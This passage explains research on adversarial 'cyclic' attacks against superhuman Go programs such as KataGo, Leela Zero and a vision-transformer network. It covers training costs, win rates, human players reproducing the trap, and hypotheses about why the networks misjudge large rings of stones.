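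Wang and colleagues call this distance moves-to-capture, the number of moves from the victim's last chance to the capture. They measured it in 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits and 25 at ten million. The mean was 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.4 at ten million, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The distance was only three moves in six of the games at 1,600 visits, but at least five in every game at ten million. The games at 1,600 visits came from an earlier version of the adversary, so the final version had probably learned to set deeper traps during its extra training against victims that search more. Shallow traps may also have stopped working, so that only deep ones appear among the wins.

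More search improves KataGo's play in these positions. Pelrine selected ten positions in which a victim using 1,600 visits had missed its last chance to save the game. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether its preferred move won. KataGo found a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000.

These positions came from the earlier adversary, whose traps were shallower. The researchers also randomly chose five games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary at one million visits. They took the last position that KataGo could still have won in each game and gave KataGo a billion visits to choose a move. It chose a losing move in all five. At ten million visits an hour, a billion would take about four days for a single move. Five positions are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they make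 it unlikely that a faster computer alone would solve the problem.

### The cost of the attack

Training the final adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 GPU, or about six years. The team used a mixture of mostly newer GPUs, on which it took about 933 GPU-days. The training used about 109 times as much compute as the pass-adversary needed, but only 14 percent of the estimated compute for training KataGo's 2022 network. Since the estimate for KataGo is a lower bound, the true share may be smaller.

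The adversary played about a million training games, less than 2 percent as many as KataGo. The percentage is higher when measured in compute because the last steps of the adversary's curriculum took so much computation.

A less ambitious attacker could have stopped much earlier. Against the patched network at 4,096 visits, the win rate rose as follows during training:

| Compute (V100 GPU-days) | Share of KataGo's training compute | Win rate |
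|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

Almost half of the total compute therefore added less than two percentage points to the win rate against this victim. These figures also exclude KataGo's finished networks, which the attacker did not have to train and uses both as training partners and to predict the victim's moves.

Against a victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 search visits of its own. Beyond 600, its win rate stayed level or possibly fell. Wang and colleagues conclude that its strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. One likely reason is that A-MCTS-S ignores the victim's search when it predicts replies, and extra visits do not correct this. If the adversary predicts that the victim will leave the ring undefended, it may delay the capture by a turn and lose its chance when the victim's search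 finds the defense.

The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, and in five of those it had held a winning position before making a mistake. The researchers went back to the last winning position in each of the five and let the adversary choose again with A-MCTS-R, which simulates the victim's search, using 600 adversary visits each time. The adversary found the right move in two positions with 10 simulated victim visits, three with 100, four with 10,000 and all five with 100,000. A more accurate model of the opponent thus fixed errors that the ordinary version had made with the same number of adversary visits.

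Full A-MCTS-R would take far too much computation against a victim with a million visits, but a partial simulation might be feasible. Simulating 100 victim visits for each of the adversary's 600 adds about 60,000 visits per move, far fewer than the victim's million. Partial simulation generally raised the win rate of a weaker version of the adversary against KataGo at 8,192 visits, although the trend was uneven and each setting had only 48 games.

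### How the strategy developed

The adversary was not programmed to make rings, and it did not make them at first. Pelrine tracked its development by sampling games at roughly every tenth of its 545-million-step training run. He sampled five games against each of four victims: an early KataGo network, a stronger one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the 2022 network both without search and with 4,096 visits. All four had the passing patch.

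At first the adversary beat only the early network, which often misjudged liberties when it played without search. Pelrine could not find a consistent plan in these games.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary was regularly beating the two stronger networks when they did not search. It now got the victim to build a large group with few liberties, and surrounded that group with kos and single stones in atari. The victim often filled one of the group's last two liberties to connect it to another group, and the adversary then captured both. The group was sometimes a ring, but more often it was not. The victim could usually save the group until the last move, so even moderate search stopped this attack. The adversary still won almost no games against the 2022 network with 4,096 visits.

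Meanwhile the adversary began losing to the early network it had beaten before. When far ahead, that network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and it captured stray stones even when other moves were worth more points. Some of those captures happened to save the large group, but Pelrine does not think the network understood the traps better. The stronger networks usually played the more valuable move elsewhere, which is better in ordinary games but here gave the adversary the time it needed.

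From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly used rings. It still struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million steps, probably because too many of its traps were only one or two moves deep. The successful attacks on the victim with 4,096 visits all seemed to have a moves-to-capture of at least three. As the adversary learned to build rings whose capture became unavoidable earlier, it started to win consistently against stronger search.

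### Amateurs against the adversary

The adversary remained a poor Go player. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a Go novice, played the final version twice. *Human games*, on the project's website, records that he won by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black. He beat the pass-adversary by much more, 314.5 and 253.5 points on a 361-point board.

Two games by one of the researchers are thin evidence, so the team also put the cyclic adversary on the online server KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. It played more than 2,300 games, and KGS ranked it at around 17 kyu. That is a novice's rank, since amateur grades on the server run from 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, followed by the dan grades. Some of its opponents were other programs, and it managed to use the cyclic attack against them. If those games counted towards its rank, it may be even weaker against people than 17 kyu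 suggests.

The comparison is not quite fair to the adversary. In all these games, its search predicted the opponent's moves with KataGo's network, which models a human novice badly. It might have set better traps with an accurate model of its opponent. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would have made much difference, because the adversary often fails even against KataGo networks other than those it was trained to beat, but they did not test this with a model of human play. Still, the adversary lost to Wang as one would expect of a weak player, and KataGo lost to the adversary from positions that a beginner could have saved.

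## Can people carry out the attack, and do other programs fall to it?

The cyclic adversary chose its moves with a network trained on about a million games, and it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. Kellin Pelrine, the research team's expert player, studied records of the adversary's games and then tried the same strategy with no computer help, according to *Human games*.

Wang and colleagues describe his games as following the adversary's plan. While building the trap, he also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

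### Pelrine's games

Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits per move. The adversary faced far more search, at ten million visits, but Wang and colleagues rate the 2022 network as superhuman above 128 playouts, and 100,000 is nearly 800 times that. Pelrine also faced a newer network, which Wu had trained for a tournament. It should be at least as strong as the one the adversary learned to beat.

Pelrine played White against KataGo and had his inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the stones so that filling in the missing part of the ring was Black's best move, so KataGo could complete the ring without blundering. White had surrounded the ring by move 122. By move 210 none of its stones could escape, and KataGo resigned.

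Pelrine took more of a risk against Leela Zero, also at 100,000 visits. After move 95 he passed up a safe connecting move to encircle the ring. At move 156 Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it did not, and it resigned at move 199. He played nine more games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits and won six.

Pelrine played his longest series on the server KGS against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection to the researchers. It was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games (93 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 68 to almost 100 percent). In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. His record against Leela Zero looks worse, but both series were so short that the difference could easily be due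 to chance.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with these stones on the board. Between amateurs, one stone makes up for a difference of roughly one grade, so a 6-dan player would normally give nine stones, the usual maximum, to someone of about 4 kyu. The gaps between top players are much smaller, and according to an old saying, a leading professional would need only about three stones against God. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or program.

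The handicap made the attack harder to set up, because the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. At move 141 his encirclement still had many gaps, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important stones. It did neither, and by move 227 it had lost its ring of stones and resigned.

### The newspaper story

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2023, reporting that the human player had won 14 of 15 games. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* and Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* repeat that count, and Choi dates the report to 18 February. The count agrees with the appendix in which Wang and colleagues describe the games, but it covers only the even games against JBXKata005, leaving out the handicap wins and the three losses to Leela Zero.

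Some details changed as the story was retold. Choi ranks Pelrine second among American amateurs, whereas the Financial Times had placed him one level below the top amateur rank. Choi also calls Pelrine's win the first by a human over a Go program since Lee Sedol's in 2016, although a player on another server had reported beating a KataGo bot about two months earlier. Pelrine was one of the researchers and worked out how to play the strategy from the game records, but PC Gamer describes the researchers as giving him a plan that their program had worked out.

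### What "amateur" means here

Tseng (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, calls Pelrine an amateur, while Wang and colleagues call him an expert. Both are right, because any Go player without a title from a professional association is an amateur, however strong. Pelrine's 6-dan rank is near the top of the amateur scale. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares him to an international master in chess, the title below grandmaster, and says readers probably couldn't repeat his wins.

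The adversary played at only about 17 kyu on KGS, so the strategy doesn't require much general skill if the attacker has an accurate model of the victim. A person has no such model and must judge which threats the program will answer, whether the wall around the ring will hold, and how many liberties each group has. The person must also stay close enough elsewhere on the board for the capture to win the game. This takes ordinary Go skill, but much less than beating KataGo without the attack would.

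Players much weaker than Pelrine have had some success. *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, mentions a 5-kyu player, roughly an average club player, who reported a successful attempt on the Online Go Server's forum in December 2022. This was probably the game that a user announced there with "I did it!", a win under Japanese rules against a KataGo bot using 50 playouts per move. KataGo needs more playouts than that to be superhuman, so this result is weaker than Pelrine's, but a 50-playout bot should still easily beat a 5-kyu player in a normal game.

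### How online players picked it up

The players on the Online Go Server had worked out the method together. When Wang and colleagues published the cyclic attack in late November 2022, users studied the sample games and noticed that KataGo ignored a ring of its stones while the opponent surrounded it from both sides. One asked how anybody would get KataGo to build the ring. Another soon got a KataGo bot to give up a large group but lost the game anyway, and concluded that he had to pay more attention to the rest of the board. Pelrine's one loss to JBXKata005 happened the same way. The win against the 50-playout bot came later in the thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*.

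The title of the thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022) comes from its first post, which was about the pass-adversary. The poster feared that weak players could use the passing trick to beat bots and climb the server's rankings. He soon withdrew the warning because every ruleset on the server lets players remove dead stones before counting.

The cyclic attack made the worry more reasonable, since it works under any scoring rules. Posters joked about opening a new account and riding it to 9 dan. One wrote that people seemed to be using the trick on the Fox server, and another predicted that the ratings would become a mess. Someone later asked whether anyone had tried it against the bots on the Online Go Server. Apart from the jokes, these posts were rumours and guesses, and none gave figures for an effect on ranks. A former moderator recalled one real case of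 abuse from a couple of years earlier, in which a cheat used several accounts and a different trick that made a bot pass too early. The moderator shut the affected bots down for a few days until their owner fixed them.

*How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023) reports that by April of that year Nick Sibicky, a popular Go teacher on YouTube, had used the method in a video to defeat one of the strongest programs.

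### The trained adversary against other programs

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo learned from their own games, not KataGo's. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary on both without training it further, which is called zero-shot transfer. They ran Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo at 80,000. At these settings, each program won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits, so both were probably superhuman.

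The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 12 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent, with an interval of about 1 to 8 percent).

In an online discussion, one commenter thought these win rates were too low to matter. He argued that the attack did not seem to work on other programs, so it revealed a problem with one program and not a fact about Go. Tony Wang replied for the research team that the adversary had won its games against both programs by capturing rings. He added that a player who wins 3.5 percent of games against the world's top-rated human would have a rating of about 3245, which is among the world's top 250. The adversary did this against programs stronger than any human, even though it lost to Wang, who is a novice.

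Wang added that Pelrine had beaten Leela Zero by hand and that a video showed two Chinese programs, Golaxy and Tencent's FineArt, misjudging rings as well. The commenter then retracted his objection and wrote that nearly all the top Go programs seemed to share the flaw.

The adversary was also at a disadvantage in these games because its search still drew the opponent's replies from KataGo's policy head, so Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo kept making moves it had not predicted. If a trap depends on 30 replies and the adversary predicts each with 90 percent accuracy, it would get all 30 right only about 4 percent of the time. Real games are more forgiving because the adversary can change its plan after a wrong prediction, but small errors still add up over a long trap.

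Tony Wang said that modelling the two programs correctly would have taken a lot of extra software work, and he was not sure it would have helped. Wu thought the programs' different habits might make rings easier or harder to provoke by chance, but that the main reason for the gap was that the adversary had trained against KataGo and had never played the other two. The low win rates are therefore weak evidence of how badly Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudge rings. Tseng and colleagues found that the same adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against a later program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network.

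### How strong is the evidence for each program?

Researchers and players have used three kinds of evidence to call a program vulnerable, and they do not prove the same thing.

- **A misjudged test position.** Someone sets up a ring on the board and checks the program's evaluation. This is quick to do and can reveal an error, but an opponent may have no way of reaching such a position in a real game. If the tester looks only at the raw network, search might also correct the mistake.
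- **A zero-shot win.** An adversary trained on another program wins a complete game by capturing a ring. This proves that legal play can lead the program into the error, even if it rarely happens.
- **A human win from an empty board.** A person steers the program into the error without being able to query its network. To estimate how reliably this works, one also needs to know how many attempts failed.

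Test positions revealed the problem long before anyone found a way to win with it. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalls testing Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo (another open-source program modelled on DeepMind's) in about 2020 or 2021. All of them misjudged large rings. In another thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, he describes the adversary as the first program to aim for such positions automatically. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them, although many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years.

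| Program | Misjudged test positions | Wins by the trained adversary | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | yes | 97.3% at 4,096 visits, after training against it | Pelrine, with published games; online players |
| Leela Zero | yes, tested by Wu | 8 of 132, zero-shot | Pelrine, with published games; others, without details |
| ELF OpenGo | yes, tested by Wu | 5 of 142, zero-shot | reported without details |
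| Sai | none reported | none reported | reported without details |
| FineArt | yes, shown in a video | none reported | reported without details |
| Golaxy | yes, shown in a video | none reported | none reported |
| MiniGo | yes, tested by Wu | none reported | none reported |

The only evidence for the human wins against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and the research program Sai is one sentence by Wang and colleagues. They wrote that people had independently reproduced the attack against these programs and Leela Zero, but didn't give the players' names, the settings or the number of attempts. Tseng and colleagues later listed Golaxy among the programs on which the attack works, also without citing a game. Leela Zero is the only program besides KataGo with documented results in all three columns.

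The report about FineArt, if it is right, matters because FineArt is closed-source. Outsiders cannot train an adversary by querying its network, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo's, but a person who has learned the trick from KataGo's published losses needs only to play a game against it. Tseng and colleagues report that Pelrine later used newer attacks by hand against networks whose developers had trained them to resist the original attack.

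## Why does the network misjudge a cyclic group?

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudge large rings, so the mistake probably comes from something they have in common. All three learned by self-play and use convolutional neural networks. In 2023 Wu proposed that these networks learn a simple method of counting liberties that goes wrong on rings, and that rings are too rare in self-play for training to replace it with a better one.

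### Counting liberties from stone to stone

In each layer of a convolutional network, every point on the board combines its own information with that of the eight points around it. Information can therefore travel only one point per layer, and it needs dozens of layers to get from one end of a large group to the other. Each layer learns its own weights, so the network cannot learn one counting step and repeat it. KataGo also uses global pooling, which gives every point a summary of the whole board, but this summary does not show which stones belong to the same group.

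Wu suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from its right-hand neighbour, the network passes a total of four on to the left. Totals also travel from left to right. Adding a stone's own liberties to the totals from all its neighbours then gives the liberty count of the whole group, provided that the group doesn't form a loop.

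This example is illustrative, not a measurement from KataGo. Four stones, A, B, C and D, form a chain in that order and have 2, 1, 2 and 1 liberties respectively. No two stones share a liberty, so the group has six. In each round, every stone passes the next one its own liberties plus the total it received from the previous stone one round earlier. The same happens in the opposite direction.

A is at the end of the chain, so it receives totals from one side only. It receives 1 in the first round, 3 in the second and 4 in the third, when D's liberty reaches it. With A's own two liberties this makes six, and further rounds change nothing. If D is then linked to A, the chain becomes a ring with the same liberties, and the totals keep circulating because the ring has no end. After four rounds, A's own liberties have come back to it from both directions, and its count has reached 14.

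| Rounds | Count at A in the chain | Count at A in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 26 |
| 12 | 6 | 38 |

Each further lap adds 12 to the count of a group that has six liberties. The count cannot grow forever, because a real network has a fixed number of layers. But KataGo's 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for a total to travel around a ring of 16 stones at least twice. If the group actually had that many liberties, it would be safe, and a player would be right to leave it undefended.

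To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which liberties a total already includes. A program that explores a set of connected points has the same problem. If it keeps no record of the points it has visited, it works on branching structures but goes around a loop again and again. Wu argues that keeping such a record would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn.

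Small rings cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to take in the stones around a one-point eye, and these shapes appear constantly in training. But Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news in the Go world. Even when a large ring appears, the wrong count often does no harm. Wu points out in an *Ars Technica* article about Go that many rings are alive anyway, because a group that joins up with itself can survive on enclosed points that would not count as real eyes in an ordinary group.

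Wu was more than 70 percent confident that the limits of convolution and the shortage of examples together account for most of the problem, but he acknowledged that he might have the details wrong.

KataGo's input marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, and a separate algorithm computes these marks correctly even for rings. According to Wang and colleagues, Wu added them because Go programs sometimes failed to notice that a very large group was about to be captured. If the network only misread the number of liberties, the error should therefore disappear once a ring is down to three. The network might still rate such a ring as safe if it also overcounts eyes, since a group with three liberties and two eyes is in no danger, and the input does not mark eyes. In Wu's forum version of the hypothesis, the network moves along the group in every direction, counting eyes or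 liberties until it reaches an end, but a ring has no end.

### What happens when the ring is cut

One reader doubted that liberty counting could fully explain the misjudgment, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports his explanation. He argued that the network handles such positions well until the surrounding stones form a large ring, so the ring itself must cause the error.

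He had tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. The invented sketch below shows the kind of change he made. Black is X, White is O, and Black's outer liberties are outside the sketch.

```
  closed ring      cut at one corner

  X X X X X        X X X X O
  X O O O X        X O O O X
  X O . O X        X O . O X
  X O O O X        X O O O X
  X X X X X        X X X X X
```

Replacing one black corner stone with a white one leaves Black's stones connected in a single long chain, but the chain no longer forms a closed ring. The white stones inside still cannot get out, because they touch the new white stone only diagonally. Wu found that KataGo consistently misjudged the closed version but had no trouble with the cut version. This held whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between the ring and the stones inside.

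Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons with three pairs of positions. They constructed the first pair by hand, took the second from a game one of them had played against KataGo, and based the third on a game by the adversary. Within each pair, they changed only the colour of one or two stones or moved one stone one space. This opened the ring without changing the best move or the fate of any group, and it changed the score by at most one point. In the first two pairs, the ring was doomed whether it was closed or open. Many versions of KataGo's network still evaluated the closed and open positions very differently.

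These edits are good evidence that the closed shape triggers the mistake. The two versions of each position look almost equally strange, and the edit hardly changes the difficulty of the fight, so neither unfamiliarity nor difficulty would explain the mistake. But the edits reveal little about what the network computes when a group forms a ring. It would fail on the same positions if it overcounted eyes, overcounted liberties, or had learned to treat any ring-shaped group as well connected and therefore safe.

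The boundary between closed and open rings is also less sharp than the sketch suggests. In the games that Pelrine analysed for Wang and colleagues, KataGo sometimes misjudged a ring with one stone still missing. The network probably treats such a ring as closed. This would make sense if it counts stones as connected whenever the opponent cannot separate them, as Go players do. In that case, the running totals would have to travel across small gaps as well as between touching stones.

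### Activations in layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for where in the network closed and open rings start to look different. Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. The researchers ran nine versions of the network without search and compared their activations: the 2022 version, four earlier ones and four later ones. The two newest had been training on ring positions that Wu added after the attack became known.

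In the ring position from the real game, the two newest networks differed from the 2022 version far more than the others did. The gap was small in the early layers, but in the newest network it began to grow after about layer 11 and became large around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26 the researchers found two or three channels whose activations had changed over the entire board.

The researchers then kept the 2022 network fixed and opened the ring instead. The same channels stood out. They also did so in the hand-built pair and, more faintly, in the third pair, where the ring was safe whether it was closed or not. As a check, the researchers moved an unrelated stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels showed nothing unusual.

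Two quite different changes, training on rings and opening a ring, affected the same few channels, and an irrelevant change did not. This links the channels to the mistake but does not show that they cause it. Wang and colleagues say that layer 26 may not be the root cause, because the trained and untrained networks already differ in earlier layers. The channels could simply reflect a misjudgement that arises in those layers. Testing whether they contribute to the mistake would require altering their activations and checking whether KataGo's evaluation changes. Wang and colleagues suggest the channels as a place for such interventions.

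The comparison does not show a liberty count either. If the network were passing a count along a group, the channels should change mainly at that group's stones, but they changed across the whole board. The sign of their activations also depended on whose turn it was. Both facts would fit a signal for how well the player to move is doing, though this is a guess from a handful of positions.

In the online discussion of Wu's explanation, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network wrote that she had not looked at the cyclic attack. A group that had worked on a problem related to how Go networks count liberties had made little progress. She still thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works.

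### Why search corrects only some of these errors

KataGo's search averages the value head's forecasts over many positions. This partly cancels out errors that vary between positions, but it does not reduce an error that every forecast shares, such as rating the ring as safe.

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but Wang and colleagues point out that this alone does not prove that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves without accounting for search, so more search makes its predictions worse. More search also takes KataGo's play further from the style the adversary trained against. KataGo may also just build fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which ones are safe.

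Testing single positions avoids these problems, because the ring is already on the board and the adversary makes no more moves. Wang and colleagues tested the ten positions that Pelrine selected by hand, and six more in which the ring's capture came only three moves after the last chance to save it. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all six with 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in two of them with 50,000 visits and in five with 500,000. The last position took between 1 million and 2.5 million visits.

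Search therefore corrects some of the errors, but three moves is very little for a program that normally reads much further ahead. One likely reason for the delay is that KataGo's policy head gives the important moves a very low probability. If the network evaluates the ring as safe, moves that defend or attack it appear to have little value. The policy and value heads share most of the network, so the same misjudgement can distort both how the program evaluates positions and which ones it examines.

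### A program without convolutions

If convolution causes the mistake, a strong program with a different kind of network should not make it. When Wu gave his explanation, he knew of nobody who had tested this in Go and said he had no idea what the result would be.

Tseng and colleagues tried a vision transformer, a type of network that cuts an image into patches and uses an operation called attention to let each patch draw on information from any other patch within a single layer. In principle, a stone on one side of a ring can then directly affect how the network processes the opposite side. The researchers kept KataGo's inputs and output heads and replaced everything in between with a transformer that divides the board into patches of two by two points.

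The researchers trained a transformer with four layers, then one with eight, and finally one with 16. Each larger network learned first from the smaller networks' games and then from its own. All the games came from transformers, so the final network could not have picked up its weakness to cyclic groups by copying a convolutional program. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 GPU, less than 4 percent of the compute used for KataGo's 2022 network. These figures exclude the effect of an inefficient setting that roughly doubled the compute actually used.

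The researchers also trained a small convolutional network in almost the same way. It had a fifth as many parameters as the eight-layer transformer but was about as strong, and it learned faster than the four-layer one. Transformers therefore seem less suited to Go at this scale, and the final program needs a lot of search to play at the highest level.

#### How strong was it?

Tseng and colleagues first matched the program against several KataGo networks and estimated its rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits per move, just below the human record of 3877, and at 3974 with 65,536 visits. Both estimates depend on the same uncertain chain of comparisons as KataGo's own ratings. For games against people, they used 65,536 visits spread over 64 parallel threads and lowered the estimate to 3848 to allow for the threads.

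This version played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and peaked at ninth in the server's rankings, with several KataGo bots above it and several below. Most of its opponents were human, and it usually gave them one to six handicap stones. But top professionals rarely play on KGS, so these games only show that it was much stronger than good amateurs.

The team therefore paid two professionals to play it. Yilun Yang, a 7 dan professional, had 90 minutes plus overtime. The program won by 12 points, and Yang thought he might have fallen behind early. Ryan Li, a 4 dan professional, played two games with five minutes each plus overtime. He won the first and lost the second by four points.

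Li won his first game largely because of a weakness in the program unrelated to cyclic groups. He opened with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously complicated corner sequence. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, the program made several mistakes there, which gave Li a considerable lead by move 61. He played accurately from then on, and the program never caught up. He agreed to the researchers' request to avoid the sequence in the second game.

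Early versions of KataGo had trouble with the same opening until Wu added positions from it to the training games. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions, and the weakness reappeared in a program with a completely different network. Self-play alone left a gap in how the programs handled this opening, as it did with cyclic groups, and the extra positions helped to close it in KataGo.

Three games, one of them with an opening ruled out, cannot confirm a rating of 3848, but together with the matches against KataGo they make it plausible that the program plays at the level of a strong professional. That is enough for the test, since nobody would expect a player of that level to lose a huge ring that a beginner could save.

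#### How it fared against the attack

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer when the transformer used 512 visits. With so few visits, the transformer is well below top human level but still far stronger than the adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, increasing the victim's search in steps from 1 visit to 2,048. The new adversary won 78 percent of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the most the victim used during the adversary's training. Counting the training of the original adversary, the attack took more than four times as much compute as training the victim, though that hardly matters for the question of what causes the mistake.

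The games differ a little from those against KataGo. The board fills up, the adversary's stones stay low around the edges, and the ring usually lies in the centre around a small group. In one game described on *Vision transformer*, the adversary claimed the centre at move 17, and the transformer completed its ring at move 248. Seven moves later the transformer captured the stones inside, which would normally have saved the ring. The adversary then placed new stones in the empty space, and by move 283 the transformer had lost the ring.

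Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand, playing against the 64-thread version that had faced the professionals. He found this attack the easiest to carry out of the newer ones he tried. He gave the groups surrounding the ring plenty of liberties, so the program could not save the ring at the last moment by capturing one of them and would have had to detect the danger early. Its position was lost after move 208, and it resigned at move 244.

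A slightly deeper network would probably still misjudge rings, though Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper one might solve the problem. If 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring, a smaller board should help by giving the network less distance to cover, but their adversary still beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards. They also built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the forecast fell to 1.7 percent, which is about right. With the ring intact, increasing the search to 2,048 visits also lowered the forecast, to 6.5 percent.

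### What remains of the explanation

Tseng and colleagues show that a program can have the weakness without using convolution. They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, but their result does not show that KataGo counts liberties correctly or that convolution plays no part in its mistakes. The transformer could fail for a separate reason, although it would be surprising if two unrelated faults produced errors on the same unusual shape. The fine-tuned adversary also did very well against the small convolutional network, so it was not exploiting a flaw specific to transformers.

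Wu's counting method could survive in a modified form in a transformer. Attention allows a network to connect distant points directly, but the network can still learn to pass totals between neighbouring patches. If that works in almost every training game, training will do little to replace it. In that case, convolution would make the faulty method easy to learn, and the shortage of rings in training games would allow it to persist in either type of network.

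ResTNet (2024), a network by T.-L. Wu and colleagues that combines convolutional and transformer layers, gives a similar result. According to Tseng and colleagues, it beats a convolutional network of similar size in ordinary play and makes fewer mistakes on a set of ring positions from the original attack, but it remains vulnerable. This suggests that the type of network affects how often the mistake occurs. Tseng and colleagues' own comparison also suggests this, since the small convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformers did. ResTNet is a weaker test of the cause than the pure transformer because it learned from existing games and not from its own. Tseng and colleagues also note that its developers did not verify its playing strength.

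Tseng and colleagues tested successive versions of the transformer and found that it became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering. Stronger versions generally lost to the original adversary more often. Each time the researchers switched to a larger network with random weights, the adversary's win rate dropped, then rose again quickly as the new network learned from the earlier games. The network thus seems to acquire the weakness as it learns ordinary Go from these games. This conclusion is tentative because a weak player can avoid the trap by accident, as early KataGo networks did when they made unnecessary defensive moves.

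The shortage of rings in self-play remains a good candidate, but the evidence is indirect. Wu's figure of 0.1 percent is an estimate from experience, not a count of KataGo's training games. Even at that rate, the 57 million games behind the 2022 network would include 57,000 with rings. So if rings are too rare, it is because they contribute so little to the total training error, not because the network never trains on one. Wu's best evidence is that KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions changed dramatically within two months after he had a few tenths of a percent of its training games start from such positions. He takes this as a sign that rings had been much rarer than that before. The transformer experiment changed the network but not how often rings arise in self-play, so its result is consistent with his view of the data but doesn't test it.

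Tseng and colleagues suggest a related explanation, which is that in self-play a program only meets an opponent that judges positions exactly as it does. If both sides judge a ring to be safe, neither has a reason to attack or defend it. Most such games will then end with the ring still on the board, which will seem to confirm that it was safe. More games of the same kind would not help much, even if rings were common, because the program would still not face an opponent that tries to capture them.

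These explanations are compatible. A commenter in the discussion with Wu imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general but can learn to avoid them in one corner of the board. An attacker would move to another corner, the network would learn to avoid rings there and forget the first corner, and this could continue forever. In this example, the network's design makes it hard to learn to recognise rings in general, and training keeps replacing one partial solution with another.

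### Did KataGo fail to learn a natural concept?

The same discussion also covered the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that some concepts fit the world so well that any learner will settle on them. For instance, one can define a concept that differs very slightly from "tree", but according to the hypothesis, learners will not end up with it. If this is true, people and machines should largely share their basic concepts, even if nobody teaches the machines ours.

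One commenter replying on Wu's thread counted KataGo as evidence against the hypothesis. A liberty is a very clear concept in a game with very simple rules, yet KataGo seems to have learned something that matches it almost everywhere in normal play but differs just enough for much weaker players to exploit the difference and win. The commenter argued that the hypothesis can't be saved by saying that natural concepts exist but are hard to find, because if a corrupted version of a concept is as easy to find as the real one, the real one is not natural in any sense.

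Another commenter agreed that the example weakens the claim that all learners converge, but thought it fair to say that KataGo had almost learned the right concept. On this view, people have to design for convergence, and methods that make a network more robust would probably bring it closer to the real concept.

A further reply, which follows Wu's reasoning, questioned whether there is only one simple concept to find. One could define a group's liberties as the set of empty points next to it, each counted once. One could also add up the liberties stone by stone, never turning back, and subtract something where the group touches the same empty point from several sides. The first definition is more elegant, but the second is easier to compute because it needs no record of the stones already counted. The two almost always agree in ordinary games, so a network could acquire whichever is slightly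 easier to learn. The writer presented this as a hypothesis without direct evidence.

This reply explains how KataGo could misjudge something so simple, but it does little to defend the natural abstraction hypothesis. If simplicity depends on which computations are easy for a particular learner, two learners can study the same games and learn different concepts.

The example may also be a poor test of the hypothesis. Nobody has shown that KataGo misjudges rings because it miscounts liberties, and if the fault lies in how it judges eyes, its concept of a liberty could be sound. KataGo also did not have to discover liberties from scratch, since its input marks the groups that are running out of them. It was trained to predict moves and results, and a count that is right in nearly every game works almost as well for that as one that is always right. A human beginner learns the definition of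 a liberty in the first lesson and can apply it to a ring without having seen one before.

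## Does training on the attack remove the weakness?

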